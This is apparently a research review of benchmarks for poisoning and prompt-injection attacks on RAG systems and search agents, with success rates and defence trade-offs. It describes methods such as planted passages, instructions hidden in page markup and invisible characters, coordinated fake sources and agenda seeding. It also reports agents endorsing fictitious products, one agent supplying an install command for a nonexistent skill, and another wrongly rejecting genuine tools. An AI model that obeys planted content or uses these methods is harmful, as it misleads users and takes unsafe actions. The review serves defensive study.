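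To test multi-turn conversations, Zhang and colleagues used a language model to turn each targeted question into a five-turn dialogue whose last question relies on the earlier turns. The system rewrites that question to stand alone before it searches. With GPT-4o-mini, the attack success rate fell from 62% to 44% for black-box PoisonedRAG and from 94% to 17% for black-box prompt injection. Rewriting makes the planted texts harder to retrieve, but this doesn't fully explain the drop for prompt injection. The injected instruction probably depends on the exact wording of the targeted question, which the user never types in these dialogues.

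The refusal results for these dialogues warrant more caution. The three trigger attacks had ASRs of 20% to 73%, depending on the model, although the retriever found none of their planted texts. The models must have refused for some other reason, perhaps because the rewritten question retrieved nothing useful. JamInject's 80% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet is much less impressive given that the trigger attacks scored 69% to 73% on the same model without their texts reaching it. A control run without planted texts would have shown how many refusals the attack caused.

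The multimodal test used a collection of 481,782 image-text pairs and 50 questions, each with an image. The attacker knew the question and its image and paired that image with false text, which made the false pair easy to retrieve. An attack designed for multimodal systems reached ASRs of 68% to 96% across six models, and an adapted JamInject reached at least 95% on all six.

For the agent test, Zhang and colleagues planted entries in a memory of 10,000 items that an agent consults while reasoning. Most of the adapted attacks stored their text under the vector of the target question, which again makes retrieval easy. Success rates varied widely between models. AgentPoison, which was designed for agents, succeeded in 83% of cases on GPT-4o but 4% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while CorruptRAG-AK ranged from 51% to 94%. All of these models date from early 2025 or before, so the results are weak evidence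 of how current models would do.

### What the defences cost

The seven defences in RSB work at different points in the pipeline:

- Paraphrasing rewords the user's question before the search.
- InstructRAG asks the model to explain how the passages support its answer, and to fall back on its own knowledge if they don't help.
- RobustRAG answers from each passage separately and then combines the answers.
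- AstuteRAG has the model write down what it already knows and merge this with the passages.
- The perplexity filter removes texts that a language model finds improbable.
- The norm filter removes texts whose vectors are unusually long.
- TrustRAG groups the retrieved passages by similarity, removes suspicious ones, and lets the model combine the rest with its own knowledge.

Zhang and colleagues discuss the loss of accuracy only for TrustRAG, where most of the drops exceeded 20%. Their Phantom runs provide a rough estimate for the other defenses. On NQ and HotpotQA, the undefended system retrieved none of Phantom's planted texts, so accuracy in those runs should be close to that of a clean system. The last two columns of the table use these runs, and the three ASR columns are for NQ.

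| Defence | ASR, prompt injection (black-box) | ASR, CorruptRAG-AK | ASR, JamOracle | Near-clean accuracy, NQ | Near-clean accuracy, HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 88% | 87% | 99% | 97% |
| Paraphrasing | 93% | 83% | 97% | 69% | 84% |
| InstructRAG | 41% | 62% | 0% | 98% | 86% |
| RobustRAG | 28% | 26% | 11% | 84% | 85% |
| AstuteRAG | 42% | 69% | 1% | 95% | 93% |
| Perplexity filter | 94% | 89% | 88% | 96% | 98% |
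| Norm filter | 94% | 89% | 87% | 96% | 96% |
| TrustRAG | 3% | 4% | 1% | 82% | 59% |

The estimate somewhat favours the undefended system because Zhang and colleagues kept only questions that this system did not refuse. The questions also contain a trigger phrase. The figure for paraphrasing is especially uncertain because rewording the question changes what the system retrieves.

Even so, there is a fairly clear trade-off between stopping attacks and preserving accuracy. The two filters stop almost no attacks and lose almost no accuracy. InstructRAG and AstuteRAG nearly eliminate refusals with a modest loss of accuracy, but still let many wrong answers through. This pattern makes sense if the model can often answer from memory, because a planted "I don't know" would then be less likely to change its answer than a specific false claim. Only TrustRAG stops nearly all attacks, and it loses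 17 points of accuracy on NQ and 38 on HotpotQA.

TrustRAG does especially badly on the expanded datasets, where an undefended system is safest. On the large version of HotpotQA, it wrongly flagged 94% to 100% of the harmless passages. The extra correct texts all begin with the same question and support the same answer, so the clustering step probably misclassifies them as a coordinated attack.

### Altering the correct evidence

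RSB mostly tests attacks from earlier papers. In *SafeRAG*, Liang, Niu and colleagues (2025) argue that filters and capable models can resist many such attacks too easily, so they wrote their own. They collected Chinese news articles from August and September 2024 and used DeepSeek to turn them into questions with at least eight supporting passages each. After manual checks, 100 questions remained.

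The benchmark has four tasks:

- In *silver noise*, several texts repeat one part of the answer and crowd out the rest, leaving the response incomplete.
- In *inter-context conflict*, an annotator changes a fact in a correct passage as subtly as possible, so that it contradicts the other passages.
- In a *soft ad*, an annotator works a promotional message into a correct passage, sometimes next to the name of a government body or other authority.
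- In *white denial of service*, a fake safety warning repeats the question and claims that the other passages are unreliable, so the system should refuse to answer.

The attacker in SafeRAG effectively knows the question. In the conflict and advertising tasks, the attacker also has the correct passages to edit, which is more knowledge than PoisonedRAG assumes. By default, SafeRAG plants half of the passages in the test, three of six for silver noise and one of two for the other tasks.

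For retrieval, Liang and colleagues combine the recall of correct passages and of attack passages into one score:

RA = (Recall(correct) + 1 − Recall(attack)) / 2

A retriever that finds every correct passage and every planted one scores 0.5, as does a retriever that finds nothing, so the separate recall figures for correct and planted passages are more informative than the combined score. To score answers, DeepSeek uses each response to mark a list of statements as true or false. Liang and colleagues compare these marks with human labels, which penalises both false claims and missing facts. For every task except silver noise, they also compute an ASR from keywords, such as the name of the advertised product. Agreement with human judgments ranged from 90% to 100%, depending on the task and measure.

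The attack texts were inserted at three points: in the collection, among the retrieved passages, and among the passages left after filtering. Texts inserted later had a stronger effect. For example, about half of the silver noise planted in the collection was never retrieved.

No component was safest for every task. A compressor that condenses the retrieved passages removed many adverts and fake warnings, but it also removed details needed to answer fully or resolve a conflict. A filter that checks passages for relevance barely helped against adverts and fake warnings. Baichuan 13B, a small model, was the best-scoring generator overall, ahead of GPT-4 and DeepSeek. Liang and colleagues suggest that stronger models may be more sensitive to these attacks. This is plausible for the fake warnings, because a model that follows instructions well may also follow a fake warning.

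A keyword test for refusals misses fluent answers that never commit to anything. In *Beyond Explicit Refusals*, Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) planted one document per known question to produce such answers. They report success rates above 79%, with outright refusals below 15%, so a benchmark that counts only refusals would miss most of the successful attacks.

SafeRAG covers only plain text, and Liang and colleagues leave images, audio and structured graphs to future work. Xu and colleagues, who reviewed 135 works on RAG security, still listed multimodal systems and standardised evaluation among the open research directions in April 2026.

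### Instructions hidden in social-web pages

Text planted on a real web page must also survive when the page is converted into passages. *Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (Guo and Wei, 2026) tests this step with OpenRAG-Soc, a benchmark of 6,200 pages styled as social media posts. Each page with a planted instruction has a harmless counterpart for comparison.

The benchmark covers five carriers, or places to put an instruction: hidden sections of a page, text positioned off the screen, image descriptions, accessibility labels for screen readers (ARIA), and invisible Unicode characters. Visitors normally see none of these, but software that extracts text from the page may pass them to the model.

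The attacker controls some of the pages and knows about the carriers, but has no access to the model's weights or the system's prompt. Guo and Wei do not specify whether the attacker knows the user's question. They test sparse and dense retrievers with four language models, and count an attack as successful when the model follows the planted instruction. In the pipeline they describe, the prompt includes an instruction not to follow instructions in retrieved text, so even the undefended results may reflect some protection.

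Three defences were tried. Sanitisation removes hidden elements and risky attributes from the page. Normalisation removes invisible characters and replaces look-alike ones. The third defence requires the model to cite a retrieved passage for every sentence and regenerates any sentence without a citation.

| Carrier | No defence | Sanitisation | Normalisation | All three defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
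| Hidden sections | 34.0% | 12.3% | 33.1% | 5.0% |
| Off-screen text | 30.1% | 9.8% | 29.3% | 4.6% |
| Image descriptions | 27.8% | 11.1% | 27.0% | 4.8% |
| Accessibility labels | 9.6% | 9.3% | 9.4% | 5.1% |
| Invisible characters | 23.2% | 23.0% | 7.8% | 4.2% |
| Average | 24.9% | 13.1% | 21.3% | 4.7% |

Each cleaning step works only on the carriers it was designed for, and neither does much about accessibility labels. The undefended average of 25% is far below RSB's 94% for black-box prompt injection, but the two figures measure different things. RSB plants five texts for each known question, and these fill almost all the places in the prompt, whereas a page in OpenRAG-Soc competes with ordinary pages for a place in the prompt.

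Cleaning reduced performance only slightly. Sanitisation and normalisation together lowered the mean reciprocal rank (the average of 1 divided by the rank of the first relevant result) from 0.462 to 0.450 on clean pages. The share of questions the system could answer fell by about two percentage points. Sanitisation added 31 milliseconds to a median response time of about one second.

Of the attacks that still succeeded, 49% used instructions in the visible text, which cleaning cannot remove without deleting content meant for readers. Another 31% hid look-alike or invisible characters in blocks of code, and in the remaining 20% the user's question happened to resemble the planted task. The citation requirement helped most against visible instructions, reducing their success by 78%.

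Guo and Wei also ran the attacks on 2,350 pages from real blogs, documentation sites and forums. With the original instructions, the ASR was 22.7% without defences and 4.3% with all three. With instructions adapted by red-teamers, these rates rose to 28.9% and 5.4%. The defences cut the ASR by about 81% in both cases, but the attackers did not know the system's prompt. Guo and Wei leave testing attackers who do know it to future work.

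Their automatic detector of successes agreed well with human labels (92% precision, 89% recall). In most of the successes it missed, the model obeyed in paraphrase over several sentences. The paper says this check covered 1,200 responses, but its reported counts add up to 1,400. This hardly affects the conclusions, but it would matter to anyone trying to reproduce the check.

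## Benchmarks that plant pages in a search agent's results

Most benchmarks for search agents intercept the agent's search calls. The tester's software fetches real results from a search service or a saved copy, inserts a controlled page, and passes the altered list to the agent. The agent receives the page like any other search result, and nobody else can see it. Testers use this method because search agents read the open web rather than a collection to which testers can add documents. Publishing a misleading page on the web would expose ordinary users to it, and the page might never rank high enough for the agent to see it.

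Planting pages lets the tester give every agent the same page and repeat each query without it. But in most of these benchmarks the tester guarantees that the agent receives the page, so the ASR is closer to the conditional success rate, P(goal reached | retrieved), than to an end-to-end rate. The tester must also control the search tool, which outsiders cannot do with commercial products. None of the 34 studies that Luo and colleagues reviewed ran an end-to-end poisoning test on such a product.

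Search agents also encounter unreliable pages that no tester planted. Dong and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write a plausible query for each of 1,000 fictional users and then inspect the top Google results. It flagged 380 of 8,933 pages (4.3%) as probable content farms, sites that publish shallow text in bulk to attract search traffic. The researchers also put 1,000 yes-or-no health questions to Qwen3-8B, a small open model from 2025, with and without search. Search changed 46 of the answers, mostly towards accepting risky treatments. In one real incident, a developer lost about $2,500 after using code that ChatGPT had taken from an unreliable GitHub page.

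### How SafeSearch builds and runs a case

SafeSearch, the benchmark by Dong and colleagues, has 60 cases for each of five risks: advertising, bias, harmful advice, prompt injection and misinformation. The user's question is always innocent. In one advertising case, the user asks which antivirus software best protects a Windows 11 computer against ransomware, and the agent may recommend whatever product the planted page promotes. Zhan and colleagues use the name SafeSearch for a separate work, in which the attack comes through the query.

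OpenAI's o4-mini wrote the cases in three steps. It first imagined a realistic situation in which the risk could arise. It then chose a harmful outcome and a type of website that could cause it. It set the events after the end of the tested models' training data, because an outdated page among several current ones would have been an unrealistic test. Finally, it wrote guidelines for the page and a checklist for judging the agent's answer. A cheaper model, GPT-4.1-mini, wrote the page itself, dated to the day of the test, and later applied the checklist. The instructions for writing the page did not ask for it to be persuasive, and a version that did raised the ASR.

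Each case then had to pass two filters, with Qwen3-8B as the baseline agent. Harm had to occur with the planted page (attainability) and not occur without it (integrity). Of 2,590 cases, 300 passed both. The integrity filter seems to have worked well for other models too, since the average ASR in clean runs was 0.81%.

In the test, the search tool returns five real results with their text, and the software adds the planted page at the end of the list. Only the first search returns the planted page, so an agent that searches again has a chance to find better evidence. This choice is fairly lenient. When Dong and colleagues forced agents to search three times, planting the page in the third search produced a higher ASR than in the first. The page's position in the list mattered less. For GPT-4.1-mini, the ASR was 94.6% with the page first, 90.1% in the middle and 90.5% at the end.

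### Differences between scaffolds and risks

Dong and colleagues tested 17 models in up to three scaffolds. A scaffold is the software around a model that determines how it searches and what it reads. The simplest, the search workflow, sends the user's exact question to Google and gives the model the results. With tool calling, the model writes its own queries and decides when to stop. The deep research scaffold splits the question into sub-questions, searches for each, and checks whether it needs more information before writing the answer.

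The highest attack success rate (ASR) was 90.5%, for GPT-4.1-mini in the search workflow scaffold. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had ASRs of 18% and 20% in that scaffold, and about 5% each with tool calling. Only five models ran in all three scaffolds, so the table averages their results.

| Risk | Search workflow | Tool calling | Deep research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising | 67% | 50% | 42% |
| Bias | 63% | 53% | 44% |
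| Harmful advice | 63% | 54% | 41% |
| Prompt injection | 68% | 59% | 11% |
| Misinformation | 80% | 68% | 57% |
| All risks | 69% | 57% | 39% |

Prompt injection almost stops working in deep research, while misinformation remains a serious problem. One likely reason is that the deep research scaffold answers each sub-question separately and then summarises the answers. An instruction about the final answer can easily be dropped during these steps, but a false claim can be kept as one of the findings.

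Dong and colleagues attribute the lower ASRs of the more elaborate scaffolds to cross-checking between sources. Dilution probably also contributes, because a deep research agent reads many more clean pages along with the one planted page. More searching does not always lower the ASR, however. GPT-5-mini's ASR fell from 19% in the search workflow to 5% with tool calling, but was 16% in deep research.

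A user would probably not notice a successful attack from the answer's quality. With tool calling, the average helpfulness score was 92.2 with the planted page and 91.4 without it.

Reminding the agent that some websites may be unreliable had little effect. Screening pages with GPT-4.1-mini before the agent saw them cut the ASR by about half, although the screen caught only 44% of the planted pages. GPT-4.1-mini also had the highest ASR of any agent, so a model can recognise some unreliable pages when that is its only task and still judge them very poorly while answering a question.

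To find out why GPT-5-mini did so well, Dong and colleagues examined summaries of its reasoning from 842 runs. The attack succeeded in 15% of the runs in which the model discussed the credibility of its sources and in 35% of the others. They also report that the attack succeeded in 151 of the 178 runs in which the model did not reflect on the search results, but they almost certainly swapped the success and failure labels for these runs. The reported figure implies 274 successes in total, while their other counts for the same runs give 150. Correcting the labels brings the total to 150, with 27 successes among the 178 runs. That is 15%, slightly less than the 19% for runs in which the model did reflect.

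### What the attainability filter does to the ASR

The attainability filter removes impossible cases, but together with the integrity filter it turns the ASR into a conditional probability:

ASR = P(agent misled | Qwen3-8B misled with the page and not without it)

This is little indication of how often an agent would fail on all the cases o4-mini wrote. GPT-4.1-mini's ASR over the full 2,590 could have been anywhere from about 10%, if it had resisted every rejected case, to 99%, if it had failed on all of them. Even the unfiltered rate would not be a natural baseline, since some of the rejected cases were presumably badly made.

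The filter also distorts comparisons between risks. It kept 31% of the advertising cases but only 7% of the prompt injection cases, so o4-mini had to write 883 injection cases to get 60. On the filtered cases, the average ASR across all 17 models in the search workflow was 65% for advertising and 55% for prompt injection. These averages don't reflect how much harder prompt injection was against the baseline agent.

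An experiment by Dong and colleagues shows how much the choice of baseline matters. They wrote 300 new advertising cases and filtered them with two agents, Qwen3-8B and the stronger GPT-5-mini (set to minimal reasoning). The planted page misled GPT-5-mini in 27 cases and only Qwen3-8B in another 108. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) of several models on both groups.

| Model tested | Cases that misled only Qwen3-8B | Cases that misled GPT-5-mini |
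|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 81% | 85% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67% | 78% |
| Kimi K2 | 57% | 84% |
| o4-mini | 50% | 86% |
| GPT-5-mini, medium reasoning | 6% | 31% |

On the easier cases, o4-mini looks much safer than GPT-4.1-mini, but the two are about equal on the harder ones. Small differences mean nothing with only 27 hard cases, but o4-mini's 37-point rise from the easier cases to the harder ones is too large to dismiss. Researchers can still use SafeSearch to compare agents or defences on a shared set of cases, though the ranking may change with a different filter.

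### How often an agent finds the planted text

SafeSearch always exposes the agent to the attacker's page, so it cannot show how often an agent would come across that page in its own searches. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) tested this in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* with WARP, an attack that adds a short promotional text to an existing page, such as a Reddit thread. Their software adds the text only if the page turns up in the agent's own search results. In some runs the page never appears, so the attack has no effect.

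The experiments ran 176 questions on 11 topics through three open research systems, all using GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. The planted text, about 13 words promoting an invented product or business, was added to the snippet that accompanies a search result. The table shows the results of editing one page per topic.

| Outcome | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent received the edited text | 61% | 76% | 57% |
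| Report cited the edited page | 61% | 55% | 34% |
| Report named the promoted entity | 31% | 37% | 22% |
| Report named it, among runs that received the text | 51% | 49% | 38% |

Across all the paper's runs, 34% to 61% of reports cited the edited page, and 22% to 37% named the promoted entity. The abstract states that 38% to 51% of reports cited the attacker's content, and Luo and colleagues repeat this figure. But that range comes from the last row of the results table, which counts reports that mentioned the promoted entity and includes only runs in which the agent received the attacker's text.

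Even these end-to-end rates are probably somewhat high. In WARP's threat model, the attacker has only a search engine for finding suitable pages, but the experiment used pages taken from logs of the agents' own searches. The topics also favoured the attack, because people often seek advice on them from online communities. In a later experiment with a more varied set of 460 questions about medical supplements, the agent received the planted text in 21.5% of runs and named a nonexistent compound in 10%.

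Planted text can influence an agent even when it is a small share of what the agent reads. In another experiment, the agents received full Reddit threads, and the tester edited three pages per topic, adding about 130 words at the end of each. The additions were at most 4% of the retrieved text, yet 30% to 53% of the exposed runs named the promoted entity.

Attacking commercial systems with WARP would have required publishing false content on the live web, so Zhang and colleagues instead counted how often those systems cite user-generated pages. Such pages made up 12.1% of Gemini Deep Research's citations but only 0.4% of OpenAI Deep Research's. Citations are a weak indicator of exposure, though, since a system may read pages it never cites.

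A perplexity filter would be more likely to remove genuine posts than the text planted by WARP, because the planted text was more fluent. Blocking eight platforms that host user-generated content stops the attack on those platforms. In Co-STORM, it lowered the average quality score from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. Zhang and colleagues still consider this a serious sacrifice, arguing that their quality measures do not fully capture the value of first-hand advice. That may be true, but the loss they measured was small.

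### When several planted pages agree

Cross-checking sources should help an agent resist a single false page, but it should help much less if the attacker also controls the pages the agent checks against. Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, test this with SearchGEO. Their 44 questions cover health, finance, law and consumer technology, and for each question the attacker wants the agent to recommend a particular product or service. Each question has one clean run and six attacked runs, which gives 264 attack cases per model.

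For the agent's first search, the test software returns a saved list of ten real results, with planted entries replacing either the first result or the first three. The attacker therefore already has a top position. The table shows the average ASR across 13 models, most of them from 2026, and the highest ASR for a single model.

| What the attacker plants | Average ASR | Highest ASR |
|---|---|---|
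| Hidden instructions in a harmless-looking page | 0.3% | 2.3% |
| Hidden false evidence in the same kind of page | 2.4% | 18.2% |
| A misleading search snippet above a neutral page | 1.2% | 4.5% |
| One source that looks like an official institution | 14.2% | 27.3% |
| Three apparently independent sources that agree | 24.8% | 72.7% |
| An official-looking source and two others that cite it | 37.2% | 75.0% |

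The two kinds of hidden text differ only in wording, so comparing them shows how wording affects the attack. On Gemini 3 Flash, hidden instructions succeeded in 2.3% of cases and hidden false evidence in 18.2%. The model was more likely to use hidden text as evidence than to follow it as an instruction.

Chen and colleagues also varied the number of planted sources on Gemini 3 Flash. With the attack based on agreement, the ASR rose from 39% for one source to 55% for two and 77% for three, because the added sources looked like independent confirmation. Repeating a single official-looking source made no difference, and neither did moving three planted entries up or down the list.

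Overall attack success rates ranged from 0.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5.4-mini's rate was only 0.8%, but it also wrote the planted pages and judged the answers, which could have biased the results. A sample of its judgements agreed perfectly with those of Claude Opus 4.7, though Chen and colleagues did not repeat the whole evaluation with another judge. The 264 cases behind Claude Sonnet 4.6's zero come from only 44 questions. If the attacks on a question tend to fail together, its true rate could still be several percent.

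An attack can influence an answer without producing a recommendation. SearchGEO's second score measures how far the answer moves from a reference answer towards the attacker's claim, on a scale from 0 to 1. Among failed attacks that used an official-looking source and two citing pages, 15% still raised this score by at least 0.3 compared with the clean run, a shift that a binary ASR does not record.

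### The same false claim with better evidence

Some SearchGEO attacks change the number and type of sources at the same time. In *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning*, Bi, Wang and colleagues (2026) keep the number of planted pages fixed and change only how convincing they are. They cite a televised investigation from March 2026, in which the programme's makers invented a fitness tracker called Apollo-9 and spread fake reviews of it online. Several chatbots then recommended the tracker.

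The HAE-GEO benchmark uses a closed collection of 72,039 real web pages and 770 planted pages that promote fictitious brands at three levels of sophistication. Level 1 pages contain only the claim that a product is good. At level 2, the same claim appears in ordinary-looking guides, rankings and reviews. Level 3 adds supposed ratings, certificates, test reports and customer feedback.

The agent can search and open pages for up to ten rounds. A search returns only titles, addresses and dates, so the logs record which pages the agent chose to read. The main measure, the fooled rate, is the share of exposed runs in which the final answer presents a fictitious brand positively, even with a weak recommendation such as "worth considering".

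The table shows the fooled rate for five of the ten models. The first number in each cell is for the standard prompt and the second for a prompt that warns the agent about poisoned content.

| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 30% / 17% | 39% / 20% | 52% / 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33% / 33% | 48% / 49% | 47% / 43% |
| Kimi K3 | 38% / 11% | 32% / 24% | 36% / 19% |
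| GLM-5.2 | 55% / 34% | 50% / 48% | 61% / 39% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 36% / 19% | 38% / 31% | 44% / 38% |

The percentages are consistent with roughly 60 exposed runs per cell, so each has a margin of error of about 12 points. Claude Opus 4.8's rise from level 1 to level 3 is therefore more convincing than most of the other differences between levels. Bi and colleagues warn that the levels do not get steadily harder for every model.

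These fooled rates are much higher than most ASRs in SearchGEO, but the newer models aren't necessarily worse. DeepSeek V4 Flash is the only model in both benchmarks. Its overall ASR in SearchGEO was 20%, but that average includes several attacks that almost never worked. On the two attacks with several supporting sources, its ASR was 34% and 61%, broadly similar to its 44% on level 3 of HAE-GEO. A benchmark's mix of attacks can affect the overall rate as much as the choice of model.

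### Recognising, checking and recovering

A low fooled rate does not show that an agent understood what was wrong with the planted pages. It may have preferred a well-known brand for unrelated reasons. Bi and colleagues therefore split each run into several observable events:

- *Exposure*: the agent sees a planted result that names the fictitious brand.
- *Adoption*: before its final answer, it treats the brand as a candidate or accepts a claim about it.
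- *Verification*: it searches for independent evidence about the brand and opens a new page that the attacker does not control.
- *Recovery*: after adopting the brand, it verifies the claim and leaves the brand out of its recommendations.
- *Endorsement*: its final answer presents the brand positively.

GPT-5.5 also scored how well the agent recognised that the evidence was unreliable, on a scale from 0 to 2. With the standard prompt, the average fell from 1.02 on level 1 to 0.33 on level 3. With the warning, scores were higher but still fell by 0.51. Bi and colleagues call this pattern the "corroboration trap", in which apparent confirmation makes bad evidence harder to discount.

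Agents rarely checked suspicious brands on their own. They did so in about 2% of exposed runs with the standard prompt and 17% with the warning. With the warning, agents checked at almost the same rate on all three levels, even as the pages became more convincing, but the fooled rate rose from 29% on level 1 to 39% on level 3. Bi and colleagues suggest that the checks less often changed the agent's conclusion.

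There is little direct evidence for this explanation. Among runs with the warning in which agents adopted the brand and then verified it, they recovered in 9 of 11 on level 1 (82%), 6 of 9 on level 2 (67%) and 2 of 3 on level 3 (67%). A different outcome in a single level 3 run could have changed that level's rate by 33 points. Recovery could not be measured for GPT-5.6 Sol because the logs contained no text between the tool calls and the final answer.

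The effect of interactive search is better supported. Bi and colleagues also gave Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-27B the same questions in a simpler setup, where a single search returned the full text of the top pages. Both models endorsed fewer fictitious brands when they could search and open pages themselves, even among questions where both setups had exposed them to planted content. But their ability to recognise bad evidence improved only modestly, and the improvement was often not statistically clear.

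Turning on explicit reasoning helped more consistently. With the standard prompt, it lowered the fooled rate from 48% to 38% for Kimi K3 and from 50% to 34% for Qwen3.8-27B, and recognition also improved. Dong and colleagues had found no clear benefit from increasing the reasoning effort of GPT-5-mini or Gemini 2.5 Flash. The two results are compatible if turning reasoning on helps a lot and increasing it further adds little, though the models and tasks also differ.

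Warning prompts also look more useful in HAE-GEO and SearchGEO than in SafeSearch, but not for every model. In HAE-GEO, the warning cut Kimi K3's fooled rate on level 3 by almost half but hardly affected GPT-5.6 Sol. In SearchGEO, a longer defensive prompt that asked agents to examine and compare sources lowered the ASR of three models by 7 to 11 points. The HAE-GEO warning also added an average of 1.8 tool calls per question, increased token use by about 25% and made all ten models' answers at least slightly less useful.

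### Changing the criteria instead of the facts

A research agent decides what to look for partly based on what it has already read. Luo and colleagues exploit this in an attack they call agenda seeding. The planted content introduces a made-up criterion for comparing products, and the agent may then organise its research around it. The content gives the agent no instructions and doesn't have to claim that one product is the best. In the garden centre example, a page might present an invented durability index as the standard way to compare weeding forks.

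Luo and colleagues tested agenda seeding in 3,520 research runs in an offline sandbox, comparing it with generative engine optimization (GEO) and prompt injection under the same budget. Agenda seeding made the attacker's target the top recommendation in 16% to 28% of reports, while the other two attacks had almost no effect.

The failure of prompt injection is consistent with the other benchmarks. In SafeSearch, injection succeeded in 11% of deep research runs, and hidden instructions hardly ever worked in SearchGEO. The failure of GEO is harder to generalise. Planted pages with false supporting evidence did well in both SearchGEO and HAE-GEO, so "GEO" covers attacks of very different strength. A top recommendation is also a stricter goal than a positive mention, which counts as a success in HAE-GEO.

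Neither injection detection nor tying the agent's searches more closely to the user's original question helped against agenda seeding. Prompting the agent to verify claims lowered the attack's success rate but made the agent's reports less useful. Luo and colleagues propose provenance tagging, which marks where content came from, and report that it did not reduce the quality of the research. But an attacker could get around it by spreading the bait across several websites. In SearchGEO, attacks also succeeded more often when several sources agreed.

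### Agent design and tool-use benchmarks

SearchGEO mainly compares models within one agent design, whereas *Agent-Fence* (2026) keeps the base model fixed and varies how the agent controls its work, stores memories, receives permissions and delegates tasks. *Agent-Fence* covers 14 classes of attack on eight types of agent, and counts a security failure when there is evidence that the agent has strayed from its intended goal or exceeded its authority. Luo and colleagues report that the highest risks were wallet draining, confusion over authorisation, retrieval poisoning and manipulation of the agent's plan.

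Holding the model fixed makes it easier to attribute a failure to the agent design, but the result may not apply to other models. Chen and colleagues found that the effect of the design depended on the model when they moved three models into OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework. The overall attack success rate (ASR) fell by 7 points for DeepSeek V4 Flash and 4 points for MiniMax M2.7, but rose by 3 points for Gemini 3 Flash. Gemini's ASR rose by 32 points for attacks with one official-looking source. Testers therefore can't measure the security of a model or an agent design once and reuse the result for other combinations.

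AgentDojo, InjecAgent and WASP are benchmarks of indirect prompt injection for agents that carry out tasks. In AgentDojo and InjecAgent, the agent uses tools such as email or banking software, and the attacker's instructions arrive in the data that a tool returns. In WASP, the agent operates websites in a sandbox, and the instructions appear in the websites' content. All three measure whether the agent acts on the attacker's instructions, for example by sending private data to the wrong person.

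These tests are relevant to search agents, which also read untrusted text while working for a user. But they do not test whether an agent can judge conflicting sources. A page of false reviews contains no unauthorised instruction, so an agent could resist every injection in all three benchmarks and still recommend the Apollo-9. The usual harm also differs, and Luo and colleagues describe it as an unsafe action for agents that operate websites and a misleading report for deep research agents.

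Both kinds of harm can occur together when an agent recommends software that it or another agent can install. Chen and colleagues tested this with ten requests for OpenClaw "skills", add-ons that let an agent do tasks such as booking travel. Three planted sources recommended a skill that did not exist. GPT-5.4-mini, whose ASR was 0.8% in the main benchmark, accepted the fake skill in all ten cases and gave the exact command for installing it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected it every time, but in clean runs it failed to give a useful answer to any of the ten requests. In eight of those runs, it wrongly rejected OpenClaw itself or a genuine way to add skills to it.

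## Benchmarks in which the attack comes through the query

In the benchmarks below, the content is usually genuine and the danger comes from the queries, whereas in the previous benchmarks the attacker plants the content and the user asks an innocent question. A user may ask for something the system should refuse, or try to extract private documents from the collection. An outsider may also read the searches that an agent sends to the web. Luo and colleagues place malicious users at level C4 of their attacker scale and these observers at C5.

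### Harmful questions and harmless documents

An and colleagues put 5,592 harmful questions to 11 models from 2023 and 2024. Each model answered every question without documents, then again with five Wikipedia paragraphs and an instruction to use only those paragraphs. Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier, judged the answers. Eight models behaved markedly differently with documents, mostly giving many more unsafe answers. Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers in seven of the 16 risk categories without documents and in all 16 with them.

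An and colleagues checked the retrieved paragraphs for harmful answers to the questions, to find out whether the paragraphs were causing the models' unsafe answers. Only 5.3% of the retrieved sets contained a harmful answer. The table shows how often some of the models gave an unsafe answer.

| Model | No documents | Safe documents | Unsafe documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
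| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Mistral-V0.3 | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |

Unsafe documents raise the risk more than safe ones do, but they are rare. For Llama-3-8B, 5.3% of questions come with unsafe documents, and 31.5% of those get unsafe answers, compared with 7.9% of questions with safe documents. The overall rate is therefore about 9.2%, and questions with safe documents account for 82% of the unsafe answers.

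An and colleagues labelled a paragraph unsafe only if two language models both flagged it, so a harmful paragraph that either model missed was labelled safe. They reviewed a sample by hand and found the method effective, but some of the 82% may still come from mislabelled paragraphs.

They also tried two jailbreak methods on questions that the models had refused both with and without documents. The jailbreak prompts often stopped working once documents were added or changed, so if jailbreaks borrowed from chatbot tests rarely work on a RAG system, that is weak evidence that the system is safe.

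A single retrieved paragraph could change a model's behaviour, and more paragraphs tended to make it worse. But these experiments could not separate the effect of a longer prompt from that of a dangerous topic.

### Four document conditions

Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, separate these effects by leaving out the retriever and giving every model the same documents. Each harmful question has four conditions:

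- *LLM-only*: the model receives no documents.
- *Oracle*: one of the documents contains the answer.
- *On-topic*: the documents concern the same subject but do not contain the answer.
- *Random*: the documents concern unrelated, harmless subjects.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the questions from Wikipedia articles that contain the answers. The full benchmark has 987 questions, but 304 of them are about explosives. Indira Saravanan and Fraser therefore ran their experiments on a balanced set of 346, with at most 20 questions in each of 20 subcategories.

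They tested five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Claude Opus 4.7 compared each answer with the expected one, and its verdicts matched human labels on 95% to 96% of a sample of 100. The table shows how often the models answered the harmful questions correctly.

| Model | LLM-only | Oracle | On-topic | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
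| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |

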